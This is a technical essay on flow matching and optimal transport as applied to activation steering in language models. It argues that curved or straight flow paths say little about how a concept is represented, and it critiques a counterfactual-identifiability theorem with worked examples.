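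Hertrich, Chambolle and Delon (2025), in *On the Relation between Rectified Flows and Optimal Transport*, compare how optimal transport and flow matching respond to changes of coordinates. Under both methods, shifting the target or enlarging it equally in all directions shifts or enlarges the destinations in the same way. Applying a general linear change to both clouds can alter which source point goes to which target point under optimal transport, but not under flow matching if the training pairs stay the same.

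In the planar example, an ideal flow trained on randomly paired points has the symmetric map as its endpoint map in both the original and the stretched coordinates. In the stretched coordinates, that map no longer minimises mean squared distance, so flow matching can produce a definite map that isn't the Brenier map for the coordinates in use. FlowSteer's pairing does depend on the inner product, because it minimises squared distance within each batch.

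The problem doesn't arise when the target is a shifted copy of the source. Every transport map has average displacement m_b − m_a, and the average squared length of a set of vectors is at least the squared length of their average, with equality only when all the vectors are the same. Adding m_b − m_a to every point therefore minimizes the average squared displacement. This holds for any inner product, so in this case steering by the difference of means at full strength is the Brenier map in every linear coordinate system.

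De Lara and Ganassali reach the same map through a causal argument. If the cause and the other variables have additive linear effects, every counterfactual map is a shift and agrees with both the Brenier map and the Knothe–Rosenblatt map. This is close to the displacement claim, which gives each concept one fixed direction. But finding that two distributions differ by a shift doesn't establish that the map between them is a shift. Two Gaussian clouds of the same shape are also consistent with a rotation of the standardised cloud followed by a shift.

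### A claim that flows can identify counterfactuals

De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025) argue in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* that a suitable flow makes counterfactuals identifiable even for high-dimensional outcomes such as images. A counterfactual is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one answer. If the result carried over to activations, a learned map could show how a model would have represented the same content with a different concept value.

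De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues introduce the difficulty with a one-dimensional example. Let u be evenly distributed between 0 and 1. Two mechanisms both set the outcome to u when the cause is absent. When it is present, the first sets the outcome to 1 + u and the second to 2 − u. Both produce outcomes spread evenly from 0 to 1 without the cause and from 1 to 2 with it. Yet for an individual whose outcome without the cause was 0.8, the first mechanism gives 1.8 with the cause and the second gives 1.2. Requiring individuals to keep their rank rules out the second mechanism. They say the context determines whether this requirement is appropriate.

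Their theorem extends the idea to more dimensions. It assumes that the hidden variable u is independent of the causes, has as many dimensions as the outcome, and is uniformly distributed on a unit cube. For each value of the causes, the outcomes must have a density bounded above and below by positive constants on a bounded convex region. The mechanism is the Brenier map, which is the endpoint map of the flow that carries u to the outcomes with the least kinetic energy. Applying the inverse of the mechanism for one value of the causes, and then the mechanism for another, gives a single counterfactual map.

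Identification therefore rests on assuming that the true mechanism is itself a Brenier map. Suppose u has two dimensions and, only when the cause is present, the true mechanism rotates the unit square by 90 degrees about its centre before applying the Brenier map. The distribution of outcomes stays the same because the rotation leaves the square unchanged, but the counterfactuals differ. The rotation can't be detected from outcome data, so only the assumption rules it out.

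The composed map also depends on the assumed distribution of u. It is the quantile-preserving map of De Lara and Ganassali with the distribution of u as its reference, and they stress that such maps depend heavily on the reference. In the planar example, a standard Gaussian u gives the symmetric map. Raising the variance of its second coordinate from 1 to 16 gives the map (1.37x + 0.78y, 0.20x + 1.57y).

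The choice of distribution for the hidden variable matters if the mechanism must be a Brenier map, which is the assumption that makes the mechanism unique. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues describe the choice as essentially arbitrary, because a further map can always turn one hidden variable into another. But a mechanism that is a Brenier map from one hidden variable is usually not a Brenier map from the other.

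### Checking the monotonicity claim

The theorem also states that the composed map T* is strictly monotone, which means that for any two different outcomes x₁ and x₂,

(T*(x₁) − T*(x₂)) · (x₁ − x₂) > 0

where the dot is the ordinary inner product. This is the sense in which De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues say that the map preserves rank. It holds for any single Brenier map with a strictly convex φ, but it can fail when one composes two of them.

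Let the mechanism for one value of the cause be P(u, v) = (0.01u, v), and for another be Q(u, v) = (u + 2v, 2u + 5v). Both matrices are symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so both are Brenier maps from the uniform distribution on the unit square, and the outcomes satisfy the conditions on densities. The inverse of P sends (x, y) to (100x, y). Applying Q to the result gives

T*(x, y) = (100x + 2y, 200x + 5y)

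If two outcomes differ by (s, −s) for some small s, their counterfactuals differ by (98s, 195s). The inner product of the two differences is 98s² − 195s² = −97s², which is negative, so T* isn't monotone.

The proof in the appendix gives a positive number because it uses a different inner product, weighted by the Jacobian (the matrix of local slopes) of the inverse mechanism. In this example the weighting multiplies the first term by 100, giving 9,800s² − 195s² = 9,605s². According to a remark in the appendix, ordinary monotonicity is guaranteed under an additional condition, such as that the two Jacobians commute (their product is the same in either order). The theorem omits this condition, and its claim about ordinary monotonicity is false as stated. The composed map is still unique, since its uniqueness comes from the two Brenier maps.

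### The ellipse experiment

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested their approach on a problem with known counterfactuals, adapted from earlier work. The hidden variables are the two semi-axes a and b of an ellipse, and the cause is an angle θ. The outcome is the point

(a(2 + sin θ), b(2 + cos θ))

Given one point and its angle, the model has to predict where the point would have been at every other angle, and so trace the rest of the ellipse. The table shows the average percentage error when θ is independent of a and b, for different numbers of times the solver evaluates the velocity field.

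| Training pairs | 2 evaluations | 10 evaluations | 50 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33.6% | 9.20% | 2.30% |
| Least squared distance, separately for each angle | 1.06% | 0.78% | 0.76% |

An earlier method had an error of 607% on this problem. But the problem satisfies the key assumption by construction. For a fixed angle, the mechanism multiplies each semi-axis by a positive number, so it is a Brenier map. The Jacobians for any two angles also commute, which avoids the difficulty with monotonicity. The experiment is good evidence that a flow can recover this kind of mechanism, but it can't show that real mechanisms satisfy the assumption.

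It also offers little evidence that optimal transport was necessary. The flow trained on random pairs was not required to learn a Brenier map, yet its error was only 2.30%. The error fell by a factor of four when the number of evaluations rose from 10 to 50, so much of the remaining error may have come from the solver.

But the pairing can matter a great deal. In another test, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues minimised squared distance across all angles at once. This made the hidden variable depend on the angle, and the error rose to 47%. The flow still did reasonably well when they changed the angle and then changed it back, because it was invertible. A steering flow could likewise return activations almost exactly to their starting points and still give the wrong counterfactuals.

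Applying the theorem to language models would require two assumptions that are hard to defend. The content of a text would have to be independent of the concept, but in contrasting sets of texts it often isn't. The model would also have to produce its activations from that content by a Brenier map, and nothing in next-token training obviously favours one. FLAS is even further from the theorem's conditions because it is trained without a target distribution.

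### Estimating a map from samples

In practice, nobody knows the two distributions exactly. *Minimax estimation of smooth optimal transport maps* (2019) studies the best accuracy that any method can guarantee from n samples of each distribution. If the Brenier map satisfies only basic regularity conditions, the paper conjectures that the squared error shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2/d)

where d is the number of dimensions. Halving the error then takes 2^(d/2) times as many samples, which is 32 times as many in 10 dimensions and 1,024 times as many in 20. In 2,560 dimensions the factor has 386 digits. Smoother maps are easier to estimate, and in the limit of extreme smoothness the rate improves to 1/n.

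*Minimax Rates of Estimation for Optimal Transport Map between Infinite-Dimensional Spaces* (2025) covers infinite-dimensional data, such as whole curves. For maps that are only twice differentiable, the error falls as an inverse power of log n, where n is the number of samples. If that power were 1, halving the error would require squaring the number of samples.

These are worst-case results. Real activations may vary mostly along a much smaller number of directions, and the maps between their distributions may be very smooth. In that case far fewer samples would be enough, but a researcher would need evidence of this structure before trusting the details of a fitted map.

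Pairing points in small batches adds another error. The optimal pairing within a batch approaches the Brenier map only as the batch grows, and De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues note that high-dimensional data need large batches. They used batches of 64 for chest X-rays of 192 by 192 pixels. With the pairing, a classifier's score for whether edited images showed the intended race rose from 93.09 to 95.29 out of 100, but the equivalent score for disease fell from 92.95 to 92.13. They suggest that a poor approximation to optimal transport may be one reason. FlowSteer's batches held only 32 activations.

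Restricting the form of the map makes it easier to estimate. A shift needs only the two means, and AcT needs only a scale and a shift for each coordinate. SAKE's formula needs the means and the full covariance matrices. When Jin and colleagues ran AcT on Gemma-2-2B, they had 72 averaged activations from each distribution, which vary along at most 71 directions of the model's 2,304-dimensional space. A covariance matrix computed from them has no inverse, so SAKE's formula would need an added assumption about the other 2,233 directions to give a map.

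## Why a straight shift can produce curved paths

Suppose that changing a concept's value only adds a fixed vector m to the activation, which is the simplest case the displacement claim allows. The target cloud is then a copy of the source cloud shifted by m, and adding m steers every activation perfectly. Flow matching can still learn curved paths between the clouds because of how its training pairs source points with target points.

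### Velocity as an average

The lines joining many training pairs may pass through the same point at the same time, but the velocity field has only one value there. The prediction of the displacement with the smallest average squared error is the mean, so the ideal field is

v(x, t) = E[X₁ − X₀ | X_t = x]

where X_t = (1 − t)X₀ + tX₁. In words, the velocity at x is the average displacement of all the pairs whose connecting line passes through x at time t.

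In the crosswise pairing of four points, the two lines meet at half time with displacements (3, 1) and (3, −1). These average to (3, 0), a direction that neither line takes. Adding a little blur around each of the four points makes the field smooth. A point that starts low then follows a curved path up towards the crossing and back down to the low target, even though every line in the training data was straight.

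*Flow Straight and Fast* (Liu, Gong and Liu, 2022) describes this as rewiring the lines where they cross. It also proves that, if the flow is unique, the flow and the lines have the same distribution of positions at every time, even though individual points follow different routes.

When the pairing is random, the lines between paired points cross everywhere, with infinitely many passing through any given point at any given time (Pooladian, Ben-Hamu and colleagues, 2023, *Multisample Flow Matching*).

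### A shift learned from random pairs

Let the source be a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, let the target be the same Gaussian centred on m, and pair their points at random. The halfway point of each line is the average of two independent draws, and averaging two independent draws halves the variance. At time t the cloud of points on the lines is centred on tm, and its standard deviation in every direction is a, where

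a² = (1 − t)² + t²

The cloud's width shrinks from 1 to 0.71 at half time, then grows back to 1. Since the flow has the same distribution as the lines, its points must move toward the centre and then spread out again while the centre moves along m.

To get the velocity, regress the displacement X₁ − X₀ on the position X_t. In each direction their covariance is t − (1 − t) = 2t − 1 and the variance of X_t is a², so

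v(x, t) = m + ((2t − 1)/a²)(x − tm)

This is a special case of a formula that Hertrich and colleagues derive for all jointly Gaussian pairs. The first term is the shift. The second pulls points towards the moving centre before half time and pushes them away from it afterwards. The derivative of a is (2t − 1)/a, so the path from z(0) is

z(t) = tm + a·z(0)

At t = 1 the factor a is back to 1, and the endpoint is exactly z(0) + m.

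If m = (4, 0) and z(0) = (0, 3), a straight path at constant speed would pass through (2, 3) at half time, but the flow passes through (2, 2.12). Its velocity turns through 74 degrees, from (4, −3) at the start to (4, 3) at the end. The path still ends at (4, 3), which is exactly z(0) + m.

A single Euler step would collapse the cloud to a point, because the initial velocity is m − z(0) and one full step therefore moves every activation to m. *Scaling Online Optimal Transport Minibatches for Flow Matching* (Chen and Levine, 2026) gives the general rule that one Euler step takes each source point to the average of its training partners. With random pairs, that average is the mean of the whole target.

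### How curved the paths are

The standard straightness measure, which Liu and colleagues use, compares the velocity along each path with the path's total displacement:

S = ∫₀¹ E‖(Z₁ − Z₀) − dZ_t/dt‖² dt

Here Z_t is the position of a point under the flow. S is zero only if every point travels in a straight line at constant speed, so it counts changes of speed as well as changes of direction. In the example the total displacement is m and the velocity is m + a′z(0), where a′ is the derivative of a. The difference between them has length |a′| times the length of z(0), and the mean squared length of z(0) is d. Therefore

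S = d ∫₀¹ (2t − 1)²/a² dt = d ∫₀¹ (2 − 1/a²) dt = (2 − π/2)d ≈ 0.43d

The curvature depends on the number of dimensions and on the width of the cloud, which is set here by the unit variance. It does not depend on the shift m, so it would be the same however far the concept moved activations, even if it did not move them at all.

In 2,000 dimensions S is about 858. If m has length 5, the squared shift is only 25. A typical activation starts about 45 units from the centre of the cloud, moves 13 units inwards and then 13 units back out. It travels about 27 units in total and finishes 5 units from where it began. Its first and last velocities have a cosine of about −0.98, so they point in nearly opposite directions. By this measure the path bends more than the FLAS paths, whose early and late steps had cosines below 0.25.

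Other measures also leave out the shift. *On the Convergence and Straightness of Rectified Flow* (2024) bases its measures on acceleration along the path, which here is z(0)/a³.

Pairing each source point with its own shifted copy removes the curvature completely. Every displacement is then m, the velocity is m everywhere, and S is zero. Pairings in between give intermediate results. Suppose each pair's positions within their two clouds have correlation ρ in every coordinate. The general Gaussian formula gives the same kind of path, with

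a² = 1 − 2(1 − ρ)t(1 − t)

| Correlation within pairs | Halfway point from (0, 3) | S | S when d = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (2, 1.50) | 1.19d | 2,372 |
| 0 (random pairs) | (2, 2.12) | 0.43d | 858 |
| 0.5 | (2, 2.60) | 0.093d | 186 |
| 0.9 | (2, 2.92) | 0.0034d | 7 |
| 1 (each point with its own copy) | (2, 3.00) | 0 | 0 |

The two distributions are the same in every row, and so is the endpoint map. Only the pairing differs.

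The straight lines between paired points are also a choice. Tong, Fatras and colleagues (2023), in *Improving and Generalizing Flow-Based Generative Models with Minibatch Optimal Transport*, list several alternatives, including one that replaces (1 − t)x₀ + tx₁ with

cos(πt/2)x₀ + sin(πt/2)x₁

The curves that join paired points now generally bend. But the squares of the two weights add up to 1, so with random pairs the cloud keeps its width throughout. In the shift example, the flow becomes z(t) = z(0) + sin(πt/2)m, so points move in straight lines but slow down along the way. S is about 0.23 times the squared length of the shift, or 5.8 when m has length 5, and all of it comes from the change of speed. Straight connections between random pairs give curved paths in the same example.

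### Clouds that aren't Gaussian

The result doesn't depend on the data following a bell curve. Hertrich and colleagues show that moving the target by a vector b, while keeping the same pairing of source and target points, changes the velocity from v(x, t) to v(x − tb, t) + b, which adds tb to every path's position at time t. A flow from a cloud to its shifted copy is therefore a flow from the cloud to itself plus motion at constant velocity b.

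When points are paired at random between two identical clouds, swapping the two members of every pair leaves the coupling unchanged but reverses the direction of travel. The velocity field at time 1 − t is therefore exactly opposite to the field at time t, so each point moves until half time and then retraces its route to where it started. Adding the slide gives a path that generally leaves the straight line and returns to it, ending exactly at z(0) + m. This holds for any cloud shape if the velocity field determines a unique path from each starting point. According to Hertrich and colleagues, random pairing meets that condition when the source distribution is smooth enough.

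FlowSteer comes close to this situation. Before training, Li and colleagues centre each coordinate of the source activations on its median and divide it by its interquartile range, and they do the same separately for the target activations. If the target were a shifted copy of the source, the two normalised clouds would be identical. The ideal endpoint map would then leave every activation in place, but the paths would still leave their starting points and return.

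Li and colleagues also found regions where their learned velocity was very small, and they attribute the small velocities to training pairs that lie close together. Averaging could also cause them. When the source and target clouds are identical, the ideal velocity halfway through the transport is zero everywhere, however long the individual displacements are, because displacements in opposite directions cancel.

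When the target isn't a shifted copy of the source, changing the pairing can change where each point ends up as well as the path it takes. In *Expected Batch Optimal Transport Plans and Consequences for Flow Matching*, Boïté, Delon and Nadjahi (2026) transported a two-dimensional Gaussian to seven fixed points and coloured each starting position by the point it reached. The boundaries between the coloured regions moved when they changed the pairing.

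### Pairing nearby points

The usual remedy for crossing lines is minibatch optimal transport, which FlowSteer uses. Pooladian and colleagues and Tong and colleagues both proposed it in 2023. Each round of training draws k source points and k target points, finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total squared distance, and trains on those pairs. With k = 1, the pairing is random.

To see why it straightens paths, suppose that the lines from x to y and from x′ to y′ meet at time t. Then

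(1 − t)(x − x′) = −t(y − y′)

so the two targets are separated in the opposite direction to the two sources. Swapping the targets would reduce the total squared distance, which means that the best pairing can't contain such a meeting. But lines from different batches can still meet, and the trained velocity averages over all the batches.

For a pure shift, the ideal flow takes z(0) to z(0) + m at every batch size, and only the path between them differs. This holds because moving the whole target cloud by m changes the total squared distance of every possible pairing by the same amount, so the best pairing stays the same. The argument about swapping the two members of each pair still applies.

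How much curvature remains depends on how far the pairing is from optimal. For any coupling, the mean squared length of the training displacements is the sum of three parts:

- the mean squared length of the flow's own displacements from start to end
- the curvature S
- the average variance among displacements that meet at the same place and time

For random pairs in the shift example with d = 2,000, the total of 4,025 splits into parts of 25, 858 and 3,142. Chen and Levine prove that the third part is at most the pairing's excess, the amount by which its mean squared distance exceeds the minimum possible. It follows from the same sum that S is also at most the excess. As the batch size goes to infinity, the excess falls to zero, and Pooladian and colleagues prove that S does too.

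In high dimensions, however, the batch has to be enormous. Two independent draws from a Gaussian in 2,000 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so all the targets in a batch are about equally far from a given source point. The largest average correlation within pairs that a batch of k can achieve is

√(2 ln k / d)

This is 0.06 for FlowSteer's batch size of 32, and only 0.12 for a batch of 2,097,152. Even with the larger batch, the cloud must shrink by half time to at most 75% of its original width and then recover, which requires S to be at least 505. A correlation of 0.5 would require a batch of more than 10¹⁰⁸ points.

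These figures assume that the cloud spreads equally in all 2,000 directions. If activations vary mainly along far fewer directions, as they may, batches would work better. In 32 dimensions, the same limit for a batch of 2,097,152 is 0.95.

Experiments show that larger batches help, but that batches of practical size don't fully solve the problem. Chen and Levine tested a pure shift using a grid of 64 small clusters and a copy of the grid moved sideways. Larger batches, up to 8,192 points, matched more clusters with their own copies and produced fewer crossing pairs. This test was in two dimensions, where near neighbours are easy to find.

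In *On Fitting Flow Models with Large Sinkhorn Couplings*, Klein, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues (2025) used batch sizes of up to 2,097,152. The time needed to find an exact pairing grows roughly with the cube of the batch size, so they used the Sinkhorn algorithm, which finds a blurred pairing. One setting controls the blur, from almost none, which approaches the exact pairing, to so much that the pairs are random. On synthetic problems in 32 to 256 dimensions with a known Brenier map, larger batches generally reduced S, which they call curvature, and brought the endpoints closer to that map. They stress that small batches introduce a bias that further training can't remove.

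Their results on images of 64 by 64 pixels help to separate the path from its destination. They scored generated images by FID, a distance from real images on which lower is better:

| Pairing | Four Euler steps | Accurate solver |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.1 | 9.32 |
| Batches of 4,096 | 50.3 | 9.39 |
| Batches of 131,072 | 46.9 | 8.99 |

Better pairing greatly improved image quality when the solver took four steps, but barely changed it when the solver followed the paths accurately. So the pairing mainly made the paths easier to follow. Individual starting points may well have led to different images, though, because FID only compares whole collections of images.

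Boïté and colleagues found that, for images with 3,072 numbers each, the average squared distance within pairs was still falling steadily at a batch size of 8,192, the largest they could run. They prove that the excess eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the batch size, when the source is Gaussian and the target is a finite set of points, but they had evidently not reached the end of that decline in their image experiments. Another option is to retrain a flow repeatedly on its own start and end points. *Limit Points of Reflow with Minibatch Optimal Transport* (2026) shows that when each round also uses batches of N points, exchanges among N pairs can't improve any limiting pairing.

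### Schrödinger bridges and the choice of reference

Dalili and colleagues base their spherical steering method on a Schrödinger bridge, the random motion between two distributions that stays closest to a chosen reference process. Each bridge has a deterministic flow whose distribution matches the bridge's at every time, and a steering method can follow that flow.

Tong and colleagues give a way to train such a flow. They draw pairs from a blurred optimal coupling and add noise with standard deviation σ√(t(1 − t)) to the points on the connecting lines. The noise is greatest halfway and vanishes at both ends. For the shifted Gaussian the calculation is again exact, and the paths are z(t) = tm + b·z(0), where

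b² = 1 + t(1 − t)(√(σ⁴ + 4) − 2)

The cloud now swells in the middle, so the paths bow outwards. With σ² = 4, the path from (0, 3) passes through (2, 3.82) at half time, whereas random pairs without noise took it through (2, 2.12). Both paths end at (4, 3). As σ shrinks to zero, the bridge's paths become straight. A researcher could tell from the direction of the bend which method produced the flow, but would learn nothing about the concept, which is the same shift in both cases.

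Dalili and colleagues chose their reference, Brownian motion on a sphere, because it has no preferred starting point or direction. They estimate a coupling between samples of undesired and desired activations, using distances measured along the sphere. They use this coupling to build a field that pulls the current activation towards desired samples and pushes it away from undesired ones. After steering, they restore the activation's original length, so the edit can change only its direction. The steered activation therefore stays on the sphere even if the model represents the concept as a straight shift.

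The reason given for using a sphere is that activations have similar lengths, but so do points in a standard Gaussian cloud, which has no curved structure. In 2,000 dimensions, the standard deviation of those points' lengths is only 1.6% of the mean, a smaller share than in any of the four language models studied. Similar lengths are a sensible reason to keep steered activations near the sphere, since activations far from it are rare in the model, but they aren't evidence that a concept follows an arc.

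The sphere's curvature also bends a short path very little. On a sphere of radius 45, the shortest route between points 5 units apart rises only 0.07 units above the straight line between them, so something else would have to cause any sharp turns in the path.

### What a curved path doesn't imply

In the shift example, the learned paths are curved even though the concept is a single direction, so curved paths don't rule out a single direction. The endpoint map in this example is h → h + m, which is ordinary vector steering, so curved paths also don't prove that the endpoint map is nonlinear or that no fixed vector could produce the same endpoints.

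Measuring the curvature more precisely wouldn't make either inference valid, because S in this example depends on the width of the cloud, the number of dimensions and the pairing. A researcher can change S from 858 to zero without changing the model or the texts.

The argument applies directly to FlowSteer, which trains on pairs, so its paths would generally be curved even if moments of doubt and moments of progress differed only by a shift. FLAS trains without pairs, so averaging over crossing lines can't explain why its paths bend.

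## Why straight paths do not show a flat representation

A representation is flat if activations for intermediate values of the concept lie on the straight line between those for its extremes. Straight flow paths do not show this, because retraining can straighten a flow without changing the language model, and straight paths can cut across a curved representation. A flow can also take curved paths even when the concept is a single direction.

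### Straightening a flow by re-pairing

For Liu and colleagues, rectification means training a flow on a coupling and then pairing each starting point with the endpoint the flow gives it. Their reflow procedure repeats this, training each new flow on the pairs from the previous one.

In the shifted-Gaussian example, the first flow is trained on random pairs but still takes every point to its own shifted copy. A second flow trained on those start and end points is therefore straight. In 2,000 dimensions, S falls from 858 to zero, even though the activations and the endpoint map have not changed.

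Liu and colleagues prove two general results, assuming that every round of training is exact. First, rectification never raises the average cost of a pairing, for any cost that is a convex function of the displacement, such as distance or squared distance. This holds because a point's total displacement is the average of its velocities along the path, each velocity is an average of training displacements, and the convex cost of an average is never greater than the average of the costs. In the example, one round reduces the mean squared distance within pairs from 4,025 to 25.

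The second result is that S, summed over all rounds, is at most the mean squared distance within the original pairs. So at least one of the first K flows has an S no greater than that mean divided by K. This guarantee is weak because, in the example, it would take 161 rounds to ensure an S of 25 or less, even though the second flow is already perfectly straight.

A coupling is straight exactly when rectification leaves it unchanged, which happens when no two lines between paired points pass through the same place at the same time. Pham, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Setting Things Straight*, work out when a single rectification makes the coupling straight, for a standard Gaussian source and random initial pairs. They compare the direction from one starting point to another with the direction between their endpoints. If the angle between these directions is below 180 degrees for every two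 starting points, no two lines meet at the same time and the second flow is straight.

They then find conditions on the target that guarantee this. A mixture of round Gaussian clusters with standard deviation σ qualifies if no two cluster centres are more than about 7.1σ apart. A second condition covers smooth targets with a single peak, which can be far more spread out in some directions than in others. Pham and colleagues show that both thresholds are sharp by constructing three-dimensional targets just beyond them for which the second flow isn't straight. The conditions depend on how spread out and how clustered the target is, and many targets that don't lie along a line meet them.

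Real training is never exact, and Liu and colleagues advise against many rounds because errors accumulate.

### Straight paths to the wrong place

The Brenier map, which minimises average squared distance, never turns the direction between two points by more than 90 degrees. Straight paths only require the turn to be less than 180 degrees, which means that many couplings can have straight paths without being optimal.

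*Rectified Flow* (Liu, 2022) gives rotations of a standard Gaussian as an example. In the plane, each point can be paired with the point a quarter turn anticlockwise about the origin, so that (1, 0) goes to (0, 1). Many of the connecting lines cross, but no two points reach a crossing at the same time, because the distance between any two points at time t is their starting distance multiplied by √((1 − t)² + t²), which is never zero. Flow matching on these pairs therefore learns straight paths at constant speed, and further rectification changes nothing. The average squared distance moved is 4, although the source and target are the same distribution and leaving every point in place would reduce that average to 0.

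Random pairs between the same two distributions give a useful comparison:

| Training pairs | (1, 0) at half time | (1, 0) at the end | S | Average squared distance from start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | (0.71, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.86 | 0 |
| Quarter turn | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | 0 | 4 |

The two flows have the same distribution of points at every moment. Only the flow with the optimal endpoint map has a nonzero S.

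Pairing within small batches doesn't rule out rotations. *Limit Points of Reflow with Minibatch Optimal Transport* cites a proof that when each target is its source rotated by 180/N degrees, swapping targets among N pairs can't reduce the total squared distance. That angle is 5.6 degrees for FlowSteer's batch size of 32. In 2,000 dimensions, rotating by that angle in each of 1,000 perpendicular planes moves a typical activation by 4.4 units. A flow could therefore apply the correct 5-unit shift, also misplace a typical activation by 4.4 units, and still have perfectly straight paths that re-pairing within batches of 32 couldn't improve.

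In one dimension, moving points avoid meeting only if they keep their order, so the straight coupling is unique and optimal. Straight paths are therefore informative about the endpoint map in that case, but this argument does not extend to activations, which have thousands of dimensions.

Liu proposed to remove rotations by requiring the velocity field to be the gradient of some function at each time. This works for the quarter turn. If R is the rotation, the velocity at position x is

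v(x, t) = ((2t − 1)x + Rx) / ((1 − t)² + t²)

The term Rx makes points circulate without changing their distribution, and no gradient field can include it. Removing it leaves the field for random pairs, and that field returns every point to its start. Liu claimed that, under mild conditions, a coupling must be optimal if the procedure leaves it unchanged when constrained to gradient fields.

Hertrich and colleagues used separated clusters to disprove the claim. Their source has two small clusters, centred at (−2, 1) and (2, −1), and their target has identical clusters centred at (−2, −1) and (2, 1). Moving each source cluster two units vertically gives an average squared-distance cost of 4, while moving each one four units horizontally gives 16. Both couplings are straight. The horizontal one also satisfies the gradient constraint, because its velocity is (4, 0) throughout one stream of points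 and (−4, 0) throughout the other, and a smooth function can have those two gradients in regions that don't touch.

Activations might form such clusters if the texts cover two topics and the horizontal coordinate encodes the topic. The horizontal flow would then change the topic of every text and the vertical flow would keep it, but the paths of both flows would be equally straight.

The corrected theorem of Hertrich and colleagues adds a condition of full support: at every intermediate time, the points on the connecting lines must have a nonzero probability of being in every region of the space, however small. It also requires the gradients to come from a smooth function and the flow to have a unique path from each starting point. Under these conditions, a coupling that the constrained procedure leaves unchanged is optimal. *Limit Points of Reflow with Minibatch Optimal Transport* weakens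 the support condition by also re-pairing points in batches. Even batches of two would correct the cluster example, since swapping targets between one pair from each stream cuts the transport cost from about 16 to about 4.

Adding Gaussian noise to the activations would give them full support, but the theorem would still be of little practical use. If two clusters are far apart, training samples almost never fall between them, so a flow that sends clusters to the wrong places can still have a training loss close to zero. Hertrich and colleagues prove a similar point with a half turn, which pairs each point x with −x. The lines joining these pairs all meet at the centre at half time, so the flow's paths are not unique. A little noise in the source makes them unique again, and the loss can then be arbitrarily small while the average squared transport distance stays near 4 or above, although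 the optimum is close to 0.

### Straight lines across a circle

Even if a flow's endpoint map minimizes the average squared distance moved, its straight paths reveal nothing about concept geometry, because this kind of transport moves every point in a straight line by construction. Once the Brenier map has fixed a point's destination, the optimal path there is a straight line at constant speed. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes optimal flow matching, which allows only velocity fields that move points this way, so its paths would be straight whatever data it learned from.

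Some language models arrange the days of the week roughly in a circle. In an idealized version, the activations for each day form a round Gaussian cluster with standard deviation 1, and the seven centres are equally spaced around a circle of radius 3.5. Monday and Thursday are then 154 degrees apart. Their clusters have the same shape, so the Brenier map from one to the other is a shift of 6.8 units, and S is zero.

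Halfway through the flow, the point that started at the centre of Monday's cluster is only 0.8 units from the centre of the circle, where there are few activations for any day. The route around the circle would have passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. AcT's partial steering also follows the straight line, so a steering strength of one half would leave the activation in this sparse region. The flow is perfectly straight for every pair of days, even though the days lie on a circle.

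A flow can also be straight when its target is the whole circle. The two most distant cluster centres are 6.8 standard deviations apart, which is within the limit of 7.1 that Pham and colleagues found for clusters. By their theorem, a flow from Gaussian noise to all seven days therefore becomes exactly straight after one re-pairing. In the plane of the circle, the density of activations at the circle's centre is about 1.5% of the density at the middle of a cluster, so the target is a ring.

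The least-cost (Brenier) map can also miss the concept altogether, as the weekdays show. Suppose that changing the day in a text to the following day rotates its activation by 51 degrees. If every day is equally common, the source and target distributions are identical, and the Brenier map leaves every activation where it is. A flow trained on the true pairs would learn the rotation instead. Its paths would again be straight, because the angle is below 180 degrees, and each would pass inside the circle from one day to the next.

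### Coordinates and layers

An invertible affine change of coordinates always preserves straightness, but it doesn't always preserve optimality. Hertrich and colleagues prove that the ideal velocity field transforms in the same way as the activations, so a flow retrained on the transformed pairs is straight if the original was. If S is zero, it therefore stays zero, though a positive S may change. The gradient constraint may no longer hold, because stretching one axis can turn a gradient field into one that isn't a gradient.

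Nonlinear changes of coordinates don't preserve straightness. We could describe each weekday activation by its angle around the circle and its distance from the centre. In those coordinates, the route from Monday to Thursday along the circle is a straight line, because the distance stays constant. The direct route is curved, because the distance falls from 3.5 to 0.8 and then rises again.

The layers of a language model apply nonlinear changes. As a simple example, suppose that the next layer turns (x, y) into

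(x, y + max(0, x − 1))

Suppose a flow moves an activation in a straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 0), and the next layer maps that line to a path that runs level from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then climbs to (2, 1). A straight path from (0, 0) to (2, 1) at the next layer would correspond to a bent path at the first layer, rising to (1, 0.5) and coming back down to (2, 0). A researcher who trained flows at both layers could find straight paths at each, even though the two sets of paths don't correspond.

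Concept geometry depends on the layer, since activations that lie on a line at one layer may lie on a curve at the next. But applying a nonlinear layer to a straight path shows only how the layer transforms the points on that path, which may be far from the activations for the concept's intermediate values.

### Whether good generation needs straight paths

*A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) and *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) both present straighter paths as a way to speed up generation. That reason for straightening paths doesn't depend on the shape of the data.

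Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectified Diffusion*, question whether straightness is needed even for speed. They argue that reflow works because it retrains the model on matched pairs of noise and images. To test this, they generated 1.6 million images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that turns text into images, and retrained it on the pairs of noise and image. They kept the model's original paths, which have the form

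x_t = α_t x₀ + σ_t ε

where x₀ is the image, ε is the noise, and the weights α_t and σ_t change over time. These weights don't add up to 1, so the path from noise to image is curved even when the pairing is perfect. The aim of the retraining is for the model to predict the same noise ε at every point along a path. If it does, a solver that knows the weights can reach the image in one step.

They compared their model with an earlier one that researchers had converted to straight-line flow matching before applying reflow. The scores are FID on the COCO-2017 images, where lower is better:

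| Steps | Straight-line reflow | Rectified Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.91 | 27.26 |
| 2 | 31.35 | 22.98 |
| 25 | 21.65 | 21.28 |

The original model scored 20.1 with 25 steps, so both kinds of retraining slightly reduced quality when the solver had plenty of steps. The one-step results are good evidence that straight paths aren't necessary for fast generation. They are weaker evidence that curved paths are better, because the earlier model also had to learn a new kind of prediction during its conversion. Wang and colleagues attribute their faster training partly to avoiding that conversion.

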